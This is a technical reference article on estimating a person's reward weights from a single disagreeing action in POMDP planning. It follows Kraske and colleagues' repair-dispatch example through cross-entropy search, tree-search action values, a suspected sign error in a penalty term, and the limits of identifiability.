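# Inferring a person's reward weights from one disagreeing action, and why the weights are rarely identified

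## What is inferred, and from what

Planning software chooses between actions by adding up their good and bad consequences, each multiplied by a reward weight. The software's users may weight the same consequences differently. When a user rejects a recommended action and proposes another, her proposal gives some information about her weights. Inferring reward weights from a disagreeing action means finding the weights that would make that one proposal a sensible choice.

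In a simple case, a repair company has two free repairers and several sites with heating and cooling faults. The dispatch software recommends sending both repairers to site 1, but the dispatcher would send one to site 1 and the other to site 2. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) presents a simulation built around this kind of disagreement. The dispatcher and the software may disagree even if they have the same facts, perhaps because the dispatcher gives an outage at site 1 less weight than the software's settings do.

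An estimate of the dispatcher's weights can help a planner choose an explanation that suits her. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a physician who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. If the dispatcher has forgotten that site 1 carries the heavier penalty, one sentence about site 1 may resolve the disagreement, and an estimate of her weights helps to pick that sentence. Kraske and colleagues have this use in mind. They also mention correcting the planner, but leave it outside their scope. The dispatcher may be right about what the company should care about, in which case the planner's weights should move towards hers. A planner that has her weights can also predict which recommendations she will accept tomorrow, when the faults are somewhere else.

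These uses need different levels of accuracy. An explanation based on a wrong estimate confuses the listener and has to be redone, but putting the same estimate into the planner's own weights changes where the repairers go. A forecast needs only weights that rank the actions as she does, even if their values are wrong.

Asking her for her reward weights may not work. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, lane changes and more. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could confidently write down the weights. Storing her choice and repeating it would not work either, because a stored action does not carry over to a new situation as weights do. The paper similarly argues against copying an expert driver's path because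 the traffic is different each time.

### Features, weights and the value of an action

A reward feature, written f, is a measurable aspect of an outcome that counts for or against it, such as the hours for which site 1 goes without heating, or a repairer's wage. A reward weight, written w, is the number saying how much that feature counts. With k features, the reward is the weighted sum

w·f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ.

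In this formula, the trade-offs between features are fixed, so another hour without heating at site 1 lowers the reward by the same amount whatever has happened at site 2. As in Kraske and colleagues' formulation, bad outcomes are negative features and the weights are never negative, so a larger weight on an outage means the outage lowers the reward more.

Suppose that only hours of outage at two sites matter. If both repairers go to site 1, it is down for 1 hour and site 2 for 6. If they split, site 1 is down for 3 hours and site 2 for 2. (The numbers are this reference's own.)

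| Action | f₁, site 1 | f₂, site 2 | Total if w = (3, 1) | Total if w = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both to site 1 | −1 | −6 | −9 | −7 |
| Split | −3 | −2 | −11 | −5 |

With w = (3, 1), an hour at site 1 counts three times as much as an hour at site 2, and sending both repairers to site 1 scores 2 higher than splitting them between the sites. With w = (1, 1), splitting them scores 2 higher, although the sites, repairers and hours are the same in both columns. At w = (2, 1), the two actions tie at −8.

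Real consequences are uncertain and unfold over time, so the calculation needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. It usually also needs discounting, which makes later consequences count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies the reward one step ahead by γ, two steps ahead by γ², and so on. The feature expectations μ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when someone takes a given action or follows a given plan. Suppose site 1 is down now, a repairer fixes it before the next step with probability 0.9, and a failed repair leaves it down for two further steps. If the feature is −1 for each step of outage and γ = 0.8, its expectation is −(1 + 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.64)) = −1.144. If no repairer comes and the site is down for all three steps, it is −(1 + 0.8 + 0.64) = −2.44 (this reference's own calculation).

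Abbeel and Ng show why μ is worth computing separately. The weights are constants, so they come out of the expectation:

E[Σ γᵗ w·f(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ f(sₜ)] = w·μ,

where sₜ is the state of the world at step t. All the forecasting goes into μ and all the valuing into w. As long as the policy stays the same, anyone who wants to see how a plan fares under different weights has only to multiply again.

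The action value, Q, is the expected total reward of taking an action now and then following a stated policy. The policy matters because sending both repairers to site 1 is better if they go on to site 2 afterwards than if they go home. The two proposals differ by the feature difference d, which is the feature expectations of the person's action minus those of the planner's. In the table, which leaves out chance and discounting, d = (−3, −2) − (−1, −6) = (−2, 4). Splitting the repairers adds two hours at site 1 and saves four at site 2.

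The dispatcher also has to decide without knowing for certain which sites are broken. In Kraske and colleagues' simulation, a working site keeps working for another step with probability 0.7 and develops each of three faults (mechanical, electrical, coolant) with probability 0.1. The reports are noisy. An electrical fault produces a report of an electrical fault only half the time, while each of the other faults produces that report with probability 0.2 and a working site produces it with probability 0.1. Suppose a site was certainly working one step ago and a report of an electrical fault now arrives. Multiplying the probability of each condition by the probability of the report gives 0.07 for a working site, 0.05 for an electrical fault, and 0.02 for each of the other faults. Dividing by their sum, 0.16, gives about 44 per cent for a working site, 31 per cent for an electrical fault, and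 12.5 per cent for each of the others (this reference's own calculation from their probabilities). The site is therefore more likely to be working than to have the reported fault.

That list of four probabilities is a belief about the site. A belief, b, is a probability distribution over the possible states of a world that is only partly observed. The standard formal model of planning in such a world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, actions and observations, the probabilities with which an action turns one state into another, the probability of each observation, the reward and the discount factor. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.) A policy here maps beliefs to actions, and the value of taking action a with belief b becomes Q(b, a) = w·μ(b, a).

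Ordinary planning uses reward weights to choose an action. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is aimed at that reward. Its practitioners usually have plenty of behaviour to work from. Abbeel and Ng estimate an expert's feature expectations by averaging over recorded trajectories, the sequences of states the expert passes through, and plot their results on an axis from one trajectory to a hundred thousand. Even so, they promise only to find a policy that does nearly as well as the expert under the expert's reward function, not to recover the function itself. A single disagreement supplies only one action and one belief, so Kraske and colleagues call their estimate coarse.

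Identifiability describes how precisely observations can determine the weights. Given the assumptions, the weights are identifiable if the observations determine them uniquely, and partly identified if the observations only narrow them to a set of possible values. In the two-site example, a dispatcher who prefers the split might have weights (1, 1), (1.5, 1) or (0.2, 1), since all three lead to the same choice.

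### What the inference takes for granted

Moving from her action to her weights requires four assumptions, and each can fail.

1. The person judges outcomes by the same features as the planner. A dispatcher who promised the owner of site 2 a visit today is counting something that the planner's list leaves out.
2. She holds the same belief about the state of the world, and the same view of what each action would do to it. She may instead have just telephoned site 1 and learned that its fault report was false.
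3. She plans as the planner does, looking equally far ahead, expecting the same decisions to follow and getting the sums right. A person thinking about this afternoon can disagree with a program that plans to the end of the week without valuing anything differently.
4. She differs from the planner only in her weights, and her action really does serve them. A misread screen is enough to break this one.

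Kraske and colleagues state outright that the user understands the features but weights them differently. The second and third assumptions are implicit in their calculation, which uses one belief and one planning program to compute the value of both actions. Abbeel and Ng assume less about competence, since their expert tries to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding". That weaker assumption suits a method that aims to match the expert's performance. It is harder to justify when a single action is the only evidence, because a mistake then looks exactly like a preference. The calculation will often return a set of weights whether or not the assumptions hold, and a reader can't tell from the weights alone that the dispatcher was thinking of a promise or a telephone call.

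### Where the idea comes from

Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before planning software existed. In a 1938 note on the theory of consumer choice, Paul Samuelson argued that nobody can claim to know by introspection how utility behaves, and he set out to work from what people buy. He did, however, advocate an ordinal version of utility, which ranks options without measuring them, from around mid-1938, according to Moscati (2019) in *Not a behaviorist*. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a consumer who takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the one she took. Under Samuelson's weak axiom, she must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion, so a single purchase can never violate it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement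 Learning*, asked a similar question about whole courses of action, namely which reward function an observed policy is optimal for. Often many functions qualify, a problem they called "degeneracy", and they proposed choosing one under which the observed policy beats its rivals by as much as possible.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) approached the problem from the planner's side in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They criticized planners that justify a plan by their own model of the task, as if the listener shared it. In their example, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A person who does not know this expects it to pick up a block, move and put the block down, so tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in her model as well. Chakraborti and colleagues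 therefore treat explanation as model reconciliation, a search for a small set of changes to the person's model that make the planner's plan optimal there too. She can accept the changes or argue that the robot's model should change instead.

The models in that work contain a starting state, a goal, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) observes that preferences and optimisation criteria could also count as part of the model, and Kraske and colleagues treat the case where the reward weights differ. But reconciliation has to start from the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the planner has a copy, while granting that in practice it would have to learn one. Kraske and colleagues estimate the missing weights from the person's counter-proposal, which *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable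 AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) calls a "foil".

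## The basic procedure, followed through a repair-dispatch problem

Kraske and colleagues work through how to infer a set of weights from one disagreeing action. Their method, which they call one-shot, takes the planner's task model, reward weights, and belief at the moment of the disagreement, along with the planner's and the person's actions. It then computes the weights nearest to the planner's at which the person's action is worth at least as much as the planner's action.

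### The disagreement

The simulated company looks after three sites with two repairers over 16 time steps. A fault stays until a repairer visits while the customer is at home, and the planner has information on customers' availability over a five-step horizon. Repairer 1, a coolant specialist, always fixes a coolant fault, but fixes an electrical fault with probability 0.9 and a mechanical one with probability 0.8. Repairer 2 fixes any fault with probability 0.9. One fault in ten produces a report that the site is working.

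A site incurs a penalty when it has had a fault for three steps. The penalty is 250 at site 1 and 125 at each of the other two. Reports don't include when a fault began, so the planner has to estimate how close each site is to its limit. Sending out repairer 1 costs 5 in wages, and repairer 2 costs 4.

The features already include these amounts. For example, f₁ is −250 when site 1 incurs its penalty and 0 otherwise. The planner's five weights are therefore all 1, so w₀ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), in the order site 1, site 2, site 3, repairer 1's wage, repairer 2's wage. Someone who gave site 1 a weight of 0.5 would treat its penalty as 125.

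At step 5, all three sites have faults. The planner chooses (1, 1), which sends both repairers to site 1. The dispatcher wonders why the planner doesn't spread them out and proposes (2, 1), which sends repairer 1 to site 2 and repairer 2 to site 1.

There are good reasons for her proposal. Suppose that sites 1 and 2 both have mechanical faults, that both customers are at home, and that the repairers succeed or fail independently. Repairer 2 alone fixes site 1 with probability 0.9, and adding repairer 1 raises this only to 0.98. At site 2, repairer 1 would succeed with probability 0.8. If both sites are about to reach their limits, moving repairer 1 to site 2 adds 0.08 × 250 = 20 to the expected penalty at site 1 and removes 0.8 × 125 = 100 at site 2 (this reference's own calculation). Wages are 9 either way.

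The planner's choice could still be right if site 2 has more time left or its customer is out. But Kraske and colleagues note that they used a suboptimal, approximate planning algorithm, so the recommendation may have been poor even by the planner's own weights. In their simulated run, the company later incurs a penalty of 125 in each of steps 7, 8 and 9. Those penalties can only have come from site 2 or site 3.

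### The optimization problem

Write aₚ for the planner's action, aₕ for the person's, and Q(b, a; w) for the value of action a at belief b when the weights are w. Kraske and colleagues choose the w that solves this problem:

minimize ‖w − w₀‖₁

subject to Q(b, aₕ; w) ≥ Q(b, aₚ; w) and w ≥ 0.

The L1 distance, ‖w − w₀‖₁, adds up the sizes of the changes in the five weights, regardless of direction. Changing one weight by 0.3 counts the same as changing three weights by 0.1 each. The first condition requires the dispatcher's proposal to score at least as high as the planner's under her weights. It compares only these two actions, although there are 16 possible assignments, since each of the two repairers can go to one of three sites or stay in. The second condition allows her to be indifferent to an outage but not to welcome one.

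Many weightings satisfy both conditions, and the distance measure determines which one is chosen. Kraske and colleagues want a short explanation, and this measure tends to put most of the change into a single weight, which leaves one thing to explain. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), an earlier paper on the same kind of explanation, gives a reason to be brief, which is that the whole model is too large to hand over for most realistic tasks.

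### The penalty and its sign

Kraske and colleagues look for the minimum with the cross-entropy method, a random search that needs a single score for each candidate. They therefore fold the first condition into the quantity to minimize, by adding a penalty to the score of any weighting that breaks it. Let g(w) be the planner's lead, the amount by which the planner's action outscores the person's:

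g(w) = Q(b, aₚ; w) − Q(b, aₕ; w).

The condition holds when g(w) is zero or negative. A score that does the job is

U(w) = ‖w − w₀‖₁ + λ max(0, g(w)),

where λ is a positive number that sets how heavily a violation counts.

In the two-site example, the planner's lead is 2w₁ − 4w₂, which is 2 at the planner's weights of (3, 1). Raising the weight on site 2 to 1.5 brings the lead to zero at a distance of 0.5, and no nearer weighting does so. With λ = 1, the planner's weights score 2 and (3, 1.5) scores 0.5, so the search should settle on (3, 1.5). With λ = 0.2, the scores are 0.4 and 0.5, so the search would return the planner's own weights, which still don't explain the dispatcher's proposal. Here λ has to exceed 0.25, or about 0.004 if the company measured outages in minutes instead of hours (this reference's own calculation). Kraske and colleagues say only that the coefficient should ideally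 make the original condition hold. Benham, Duan and colleagues (2015), in *CEoptim*, a paper on a software package for cross-entropy search, warn that finding suitable penalty constants may take trial and error.

The penalty that Kraske and colleagues print is different. In the notation used here it is

−max(|Q(b, aₚ; w) − Q(b, aₕ; w)|, 0),

which they multiply by a coefficient and add to the distance. This appears to contain a sign error. An absolute value is never negative, so the "max" has no effect, and the expression is simply minus the gap between the two action values. With a positive coefficient, minimizing the total favours weights that make the gap wider. In the two-site example with λ = 1, the absurd weighting (103, 1) is 100 away from the planner's weights and gives the planner a lead of 202. Its score is −102, far better than the 0.5 of the correct answer, and a still larger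 weight on site 1 scores better again, so no minimum exists. With λ below 0.25, the minimum is at the planner's own weights.

Neither outcome fits the paper's result, which is close to the planner's weights and which Kraske and colleagues describe as a point where the two actions tie. Their program presumably used a correct form. The possible misprint is in the manuscript they posted on 1 May 2023, which has only one version. The proceedings version, published on 6 June, may print the line differently.

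Making the coefficient negative would also repair the formula, but it would penalize any departure from a tie, including one in the dispatcher's favour. This gives the same answer as max(0, g(w)) when the planner's action scores higher than the dispatcher's under the planner's own weights, because the nearest acceptable weighting is then a tie. The answers differ when an approximate planner has recommended an action that scores lower under those weights. In that case max(0, g(w)) correctly leaves the weights unchanged, since the dispatcher needs no unusual priorities to prefer the better action. Using the absolute value would move the weights towards a tie, implying a preference for which there is no evidence.

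Sign errors appear elsewhere in this literature too. A positive penalty must be added when minimizing and subtracted when maximizing. Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, add a positive multiple of the violation, which is right for the minimization problems they test. Benham and colleagues print the same formula for minimization with a negative multiple. Kroese, in *Cross-Entropy Method*, sets up a maximization problem and then adds positive penalties to it. An implementer can catch the mistake by scoring two weightings at the same distance from w₀, one that breaks the condition and one that meets it. When minimizing, the one that breaks it must score higher.

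### The cross-entropy search

Reuven Rubinstein developed the cross-entropy method from work in 1997 on estimating the probabilities of rare events, and adapted it to optimization in 1999. Drawing a very good candidate at random is also a rare event, so the method keeps shifting the distribution it draws from until good candidates are common. The steps for reward weights are as follows.

1. Give each weight a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation wide enough to cover the plausible values.
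2. Draw a batch of candidate weightings, discarding any that contain a negative weight.
3. Compute U for every candidate.
4. Keep the candidates with the lowest scores, known as the elite.
5. Move each mean and standard deviation to the mean and standard deviation of the elite, usually going only part of the way.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the standard deviations are close to zero.

*Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) gives an example of a common setting, in which the elite is the best 10 of 100 candidates. It describes returning the best candidate from the last round as the solution, and notes that some variants return the final mean instead.

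The example below applies one round of the method to the two-site problem. It uses six candidates chosen for this reference, sets λ to 1, and takes the best two candidates as the elite.

| Candidate w | Distance from (3, 1) | Planner's lead | Score with max(0, lead) | Score with the printed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.2, 1.1) | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −1.7 |
| (2.6, 1.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
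| (3.1, 1.6) | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| (2.0, 0.8) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| (3.5, 1.4) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| (2.8, 1.5) | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

With the working penalty, the elite consists of (3.1, 1.6) and (2.8, 1.5). Their mean is (2.95, 1.55), already near the exact answer of (3, 1.5). The next batch would come from a narrow region around that mean. With the printed penalty, the elite would be (3.2, 1.1) and (3.5, 1.4), and the planner's action still wins under both.

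Kraske and colleagues chose this search because it doesn't require the slope of U. A planning program computes their action values numerically, so they have no formula to differentiate. The search can also get past a local optimum. Kroese and colleagues tested it on a curve with a lower peak at −2 and a higher one at 2. They started from a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 100, and the search settled on the higher peak.

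The search can stop at a wrong answer. On a standard test function with ten variables and a minimum of 0, Kroese and colleagues saw one version get stuck near 7.5, and repeated runs stopped at other wrong values. The standard deviations had shrunk before the search reached the minimum, and Kroese and colleagues fixed this by shrinking them more slowly. Benham and colleagues recommend repeating the search to see whether the answers agree, and suggest an elite about ten times as large as the number of quantities to update. Five weights have five means and five standard deviations, so this would mean an elite of 100, drawn from 1,000 candidates if the elite is a tenth of the batch (this reference's arithmetic). Kraske and colleagues do not report their batch size, their value of λ or the number of runs.

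### Where the action values come from

Every score depends on two action values, but the dispatch problem is too large to compute them exactly. Each site has four possible conditions and 16 possible times at which that condition began. Including five steps of availability for each customer and the current time gives about 137 billion combinations by this reference's own count, which includes some that cannot occur. Kraske and colleagues therefore use an online planner, which plans only from the present belief and replans at the next step.

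The planner builds a tree of possible futures. From the present belief, the tree branches into the available actions, then into the reports that might follow each action, then into the next actions, and so on to some depth, where a simple default policy supplies a rough value. The planner then works backwards, averaging over the reports, weighted by probability, and taking the value of the best action wherever there is a choice. The values it computes for the actions at the root are the action values at the present belief.

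With 16 actions and 64 combinations of fault reports, a full tree that looks three steps ahead has about a billion branches. *DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) reduces the tree by sampling scenarios. A scenario is a starting state drawn from the belief and a sequence of random numbers that determines in advance the outcome of every chance event. The tree keeps all the actions but only the reports that occur in some sampled scenario. With 500 scenarios, which Ye and colleagues found can work well for some large problems, three steps need about two million branches. Both branch counts are this report's own calculations from the paper's formulas. A policy fitted to a few hundred sampled scenarios can look better than it is, so the method also weighs a policy's estimated value against its size.

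Ye and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is near-optimal if the problem has a compact, near-optimal policy and the planner samples enough scenarios. That guarantee concerns the quality of the planner's decisions, whereas inferring weights requires an accurate difference between two action values, one of them for an action the planner did not choose. DESPOT builds its tree incrementally, using a heuristic to decide where to search next. It may therefore search the dispatcher's proposal less than the action it ranks highest, and estimate the proposal's value less accurately.

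The computation also adds up. Each candidate weighting needs its own planning run, because a dispatcher with different weights would also make different decisions later in the day. Ten rounds of 100 candidates would take a thousand runs for one disagreement.

Sampling error matters most near a tie, where the two action values are almost equal and a new set of scenarios can reverse their order. The procedure's answer is always at such a tie, unless the person's action already has the higher value under the planner's own weights. Kroese notes that cross-entropy search works with noisy scores in many applications, perhaps with larger batches, but that there is little theory on when it will converge to the right answer.

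### The estimate and the explanation

For the disagreement at step 5, the search returned the weights (0.680, 1.007, 1.000, 0.999, 1.000). Multiplying the planner's amounts by these weights gives the penalties and wages that the estimate attributes to the dispatcher. The last column is this reference's own calculation.

| Feature | Planner's amount | Estimated weight | Implied amount |
|---|---|---|---|
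| Penalty at site 1 | 250 | 0.680 | 170 |
| Penalty at site 2 | 125 | 1.007 | 125.9 |
| Penalty at site 3 | 125 | 1.000 | 125 |
| Wage of repairer 1 | 5 | 0.999 | 5.0 |
| Wage of repairer 2 | 4 | 1.000 | 4 |

Almost all the change falls on site 1, whose penalty drops from 250 to 170 but stays well above the other two. The dispatcher could regard an outage at site 1 as about a third worse than one at site 2 and still find her proposal as good as the planner's. The changes of 0.007 and 0.001 are small enough to be artifacts of the random search, so they aren't good evidence of her view about repairer 1's wages.

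Kraske and colleagues propose to describe the one large change to the dispatcher by telling her that she seems "to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70% of what the algorithm does". The figure is rounded from an estimate of 68 per cent. They intend the sentence to remind her of that site's higher penalty. She can then say whether the information was useful and propose another action, and the procedure can start again.

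The sentence overstates what the calculation shows about the dispatcher. The search stops at the first point where her action scores as well as the planner's, so 68 per cent is roughly the highest weight on site 1 that fits her proposal, assuming she has changed no other weight. She may put it at half, or lower. Under the same assumption, "at most about 70 per cent" would be closer to what the calculation supports. If the purpose is to remind her of the penalties, the planner could state them as 250, 125 and 125, which are known exactly.

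*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) explains a disagreement without estimating the user's weights. In its search-and-rescue example, a user proposes a different path for a search robot. The explanation compares the feature expectations of the two plans. For locating the target, these are 0.731 under the planner's policy and 0.296 under the user's path. For visiting a place of interest, they are 0.036 and 0.684. The planner's weights are 500 for the target and 3 for the place of interest, so its policy is worth about 366 and the user's path about 150 (this reference's own calculation). The user can decide from these figures whether she disagrees with the weights.

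Kraske and colleagues demonstrated the 2023 method on only one time step of one simulation. The dispatcher is hypothetical and they supplied her proposal themselves, so she has no true weights to check the 0.680 against. No real user has read the explanation and reported whether it helped. They did not compare their estimate with estimates from other inverse reinforcement learning methods, although they think such methods could in principle handle the problem. They call the example a proof of concept and ask for more thorough evaluation.

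They also acknowledge that the problem is "underspecified", which better evaluation would not change. Choosing the weighting nearest to the planner's gives a single answer, but they warn that it can be a poor approximation, especially when the person's weights are far from the planner's. For example, a dispatcher who gave site 1 a weight of 0.2 might also have proposed (2, 1) at step 5. The procedure would have received the same inputs and, apart from sampling error, returned 0.680 again.

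## Turning the disagreement into a condition on the weights

The cross-entropy search tries one weighting at a time, so it never shows the full range of weightings that would pass. If the plan that follows each action stays fixed, a short derivation gives that range.

### The inequality

The starting point is the requirement that Q(b, aₕ; w) ≥ Q(b, aₚ; w). Suppose that the same policy takes over after either action, and that this policy does not change with w. Each action then has a single set of feature expectations, μ(b, a), and its value is w·μ(b, a). Substituting this on both sides and moving everything to the left gives

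w·(μ(b, aₕ) − μ(b, aₚ)) = w·d ≥ 0.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, derive linear conditions on the reward in the same way.

With two features, w·d = 0 is a straight line through the origin, and the acceptable weightings lie on the line or on the side d points toward. With three features, the boundary is a plane. The region on one side of such a boundary is called a half-space. In the two-site example, d = (−2, 4), so the condition is 4w₂ ≥ 2w₁, which means the dispatcher counts an hour at site 1 for at most twice as much as an hour at site 2.

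Inverse reinforcement learning usually starts from this inequality. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit it to Ng and Russell and use it to choose demonstrations that teach a learner a set of weights. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) uses the same half-space in a setting where a robot teaches a person.

### Zero weights and scale

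When w = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which is true for every d. These weights describe a person who is indifferent between all actions, so indifference is always a possible explanation for the proposal. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a zero reward remains consistent with the behaviour after any number of experiments. Doubling every weight also doesn't affect whether the condition holds, so the condition can restrict only the ratios between weights.

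Some obvious fixes don't work. Replacing "at least as good" with "strictly better" excludes zero itself but still allows weights arbitrarily close to zero. An upper limit on the size of the reward still allows zero. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses such a limit, but its solution set still contains every constant reward within the limit, so the method needs another rule to pick a meaningful reward.

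Normalizing non-negative weights by requiring them to sum to 1 rules out setting them all to zero and, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes, leaves the best policies unchanged. Normalized weights can't show whether the dispatcher cares more about everything than the planner does, but a choice between two actions could not have shown that anyway.

The other remedy is to anchor the search to a reference weighting, as Kraske and colleagues (2023) do with the planner's own weights. Zero still satisfies the condition, but some other acceptable weighting is normally closer to the anchor. The exception is when the proposal does worse on every feature. If d = (−1, −2), for example, zero is the only non-negative weighting that satisfies the condition, so the search moves toward zero. An implementer who sees all the weights shrinking together should check the signs in d before interpreting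 the result.

### A search robot and a proposed path

The feature expectations in the 2024 search-and-rescue example by Kraske and colleagues give numerical values for d. A robot searches a grid for a stationary target that is equally likely to be in any cell. The robot gets a noisy reading of the target's position when it is within one cell of the target, and an exact reading when it is in the same cell. Each move uses one of the robot's 25 units of battery. The search ends when the robot finds the target or has just enough charge left to return.

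The planner's policy reacts to the readings. The user, who by then has seen where the target was, draws a path that goes first to the place of interest, a marked cell, and then to the target. Kraske and colleagues treat the path as a fixed sequence of moves, which the robot would follow whatever it sensed. They compute the feature expectations of both plans by recursion:

μ(b) = f(b, π(b)) + γ E[μ(b′)],

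where π(b) is the plan's next move and b′ is the belief after it. This is the ordinary calculation of a plan's value, with the features in place of the reward. The last row below is this reference's own subtraction.

| | Cell of interest | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 |
| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 |
| Feature difference d | 0.648 | −0.435 |

(A battery feature is zero for both plans and carries no weight.) With w₁ for the marked cell and w₂ for the target, the condition is

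0.648w₁ − 0.435w₂ ≥ 0, or w₁/w₂ ≥ 0.671.

The planner's weights of 3 and 500 give a ratio of 0.006, so the user would have to value the marked cell, relative to the target, about 112 times as highly as the planner does. If the weights sum to 1, the marked cell needs at least 0.402 of the total (this reference's own calculations). Choosing which weighting in that range to report is a separate step. But it would be strange for a rescuer to value a marked cell at two-thirds of a missing person, so the size of the ratio is already a reason to look for another explanation of the path.

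Here the user gives a whole path, specifying what the robot should do at every step, so both plans are complete and the condition on the weights is exactly linear. A dispatcher who proposes one assignment for one time step gives much less information, so whoever sets up the inference has to decide what to compare her action with and what would follow it.

### Beating one action or beating them all

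The condition so far compares the person's action only with the planner's. A stricter version requires her action to be the best one available. The two versions differ in an example with three actions, whose feature expectations are A = (0, 5), H = (2, 2) and C = (3, 0), where more of each feature is better. (The numbers are this reference's own.) With weights of (1, 1), the actions score 5, 4 and 3, so the planner recommends A, but the person proposes H.

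Against A, d = (2, −3), so H is at least as good when w₁/w₂ is at least 1.5. Against C, the difference is (−1, 2), so w₁/w₂ must be at most 2. The comparison with A alone sets no upper limit on the ratio, but if H is the best of the three, the ratio must be between 1.5 and 2. Someone with weights of (3, 1) would prefer H to A but C to both, since A scores 5, H scores 8 and C scores 9.

Brown and Niekum assume that the demonstrator acts optimally, so they compare a demonstrated action with every alternative in the same state. In the dispatch problem, that would give 15 inequalities. The dispatcher's proposal is weaker evidence, because she was shown one recommendation and answered with an assignment she preferred. She may never have thought about the other 14. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) also uses the alternative a person is likely to have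 had in mind, contrasting it with a robot's demonstration to show the person that mud lowers the reward.

Choi and Kim observe that a complete test of optimality in a partly observable problem would compare infinitely many policies at infinitely many beliefs. They instead compare the expert's policy only with policies that deviate from it by one step, at a sample of beliefs, and acknowledge that passing this test is necessary for optimality but doesn't prove it. The path drawn for the search robot would almost never pass a complete test, because a policy that reacts to readings can always ignore them and copy the path. The path could therefore be best only at weights for which the readings are of no use.

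The stricter condition is useful mainly because it can fail. If H were (2, 1) and the other actions stayed the same, beating A would require a ratio of at least 2, and beating C would require a ratio of at most 1. No non-negative weights except zero would meet both requirements, even though H gives more of feature 1 than A and more of feature 2 than C. Choosing A one time in three and C otherwise would give (2, 1.67) on average, which matches H on the first feature and beats it on the second.

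The pairwise condition would not reveal this. The nearest weights to (1, 1) at which H ties with A are (1, 0.5), where both score 2.5. C scores 3 at those weights, so the procedure would have returned weights under which the person should have proposed something other than H.

An impossible result like this means that at least one assumption is false or that the action values are inaccurate. One assumption that may be false is that the person's objective is a weighted sum. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of an owner of mining equipment who can send it to a place with one mineral, a place with another, or a place with less of both. He may prefer the third place because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even if no prices would make it the most profitable. The survey concludes that his objective is not linear.

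*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) studies one objective of this sort, which is to make the smallest of several totals as large as possible. In an example the paper takes from earlier work, three actions earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With weights that sum to 1, the third action earns 1 and the better of the other two earns at least 1.5. In this reference's own reading of the example, a dispatcher who had to repeat one action and did not want to neglect either site would sensibly choose the third, even though no such weights make it the best choice.

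For a single disagreement, it seems best to estimate the weights from the pairwise condition, which adds nothing to what the person claimed, and to use the stricter test as a warning. The test takes little extra computation because a tree search already produces values for all the actions at the root, though it may have explored some of them only briefly.

### What the person would do next

Brown and Niekum know which policy follows each action because it is the policy they want to teach. When we see only one proposal from a dispatcher, we don't know what she would decide later.

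The simplest approach is to assume that the planner's current policy follows either action, which keeps the condition a half-space. This assumes the dispatcher accepts the rest of the plan and would change only one step, which is reasonable if she will be approving the planner's recommendations again at the next step. However, it undervalues a proposal that makes sense only as the start of a different plan.

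Assuming the wrong continuation can move the boundary a long way. Kraske and colleagues list their fixed path as a shortcoming because a real user would probably respond to new information. Suppose that responding raised the user's expectation for finding the target from 0.296 to 0.5, and that the user visited the marked cell as often as before. The required ratio would drop from 0.671 to 0.356 (this reference's own calculation).

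The 2023 dispatch procedure replans for every candidate weighting, so the decisions after both actions change with w and the action value is no longer linear in w. Each possible continuation has a value linear in w, and the action value at each w is the highest of these. It is therefore a convex function, whose graph is made of straight pieces and bends only upwards. Park and colleagues prove that the optimal value has this form in fully observed problems. In their example with (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), the best obtainable reward per step is three times the larger weight, so it falls from 3 to 1.5 as w₁ rises from 0 to 0.5, then climbs back to 3 as w₁ reaches 1.

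The condition on the weights concerns the difference between two such convex functions, and that difference can rise and fall repeatedly. In an example made up for this reference, the planner's action is to split the repairers between two sites, which saves 3 hours of outage at each. The dispatcher wants both repairers to fetch a replacement unit first, which they could then fit at either site, saving 4 hours there and none at the other. With weights that sum to 1, the planner's action is worth 3, and the dispatcher's is worth 4 times the larger weight. Her action is therefore at least as good when w₁ is 0.75 or more, or 0.25 or less, but not in between.

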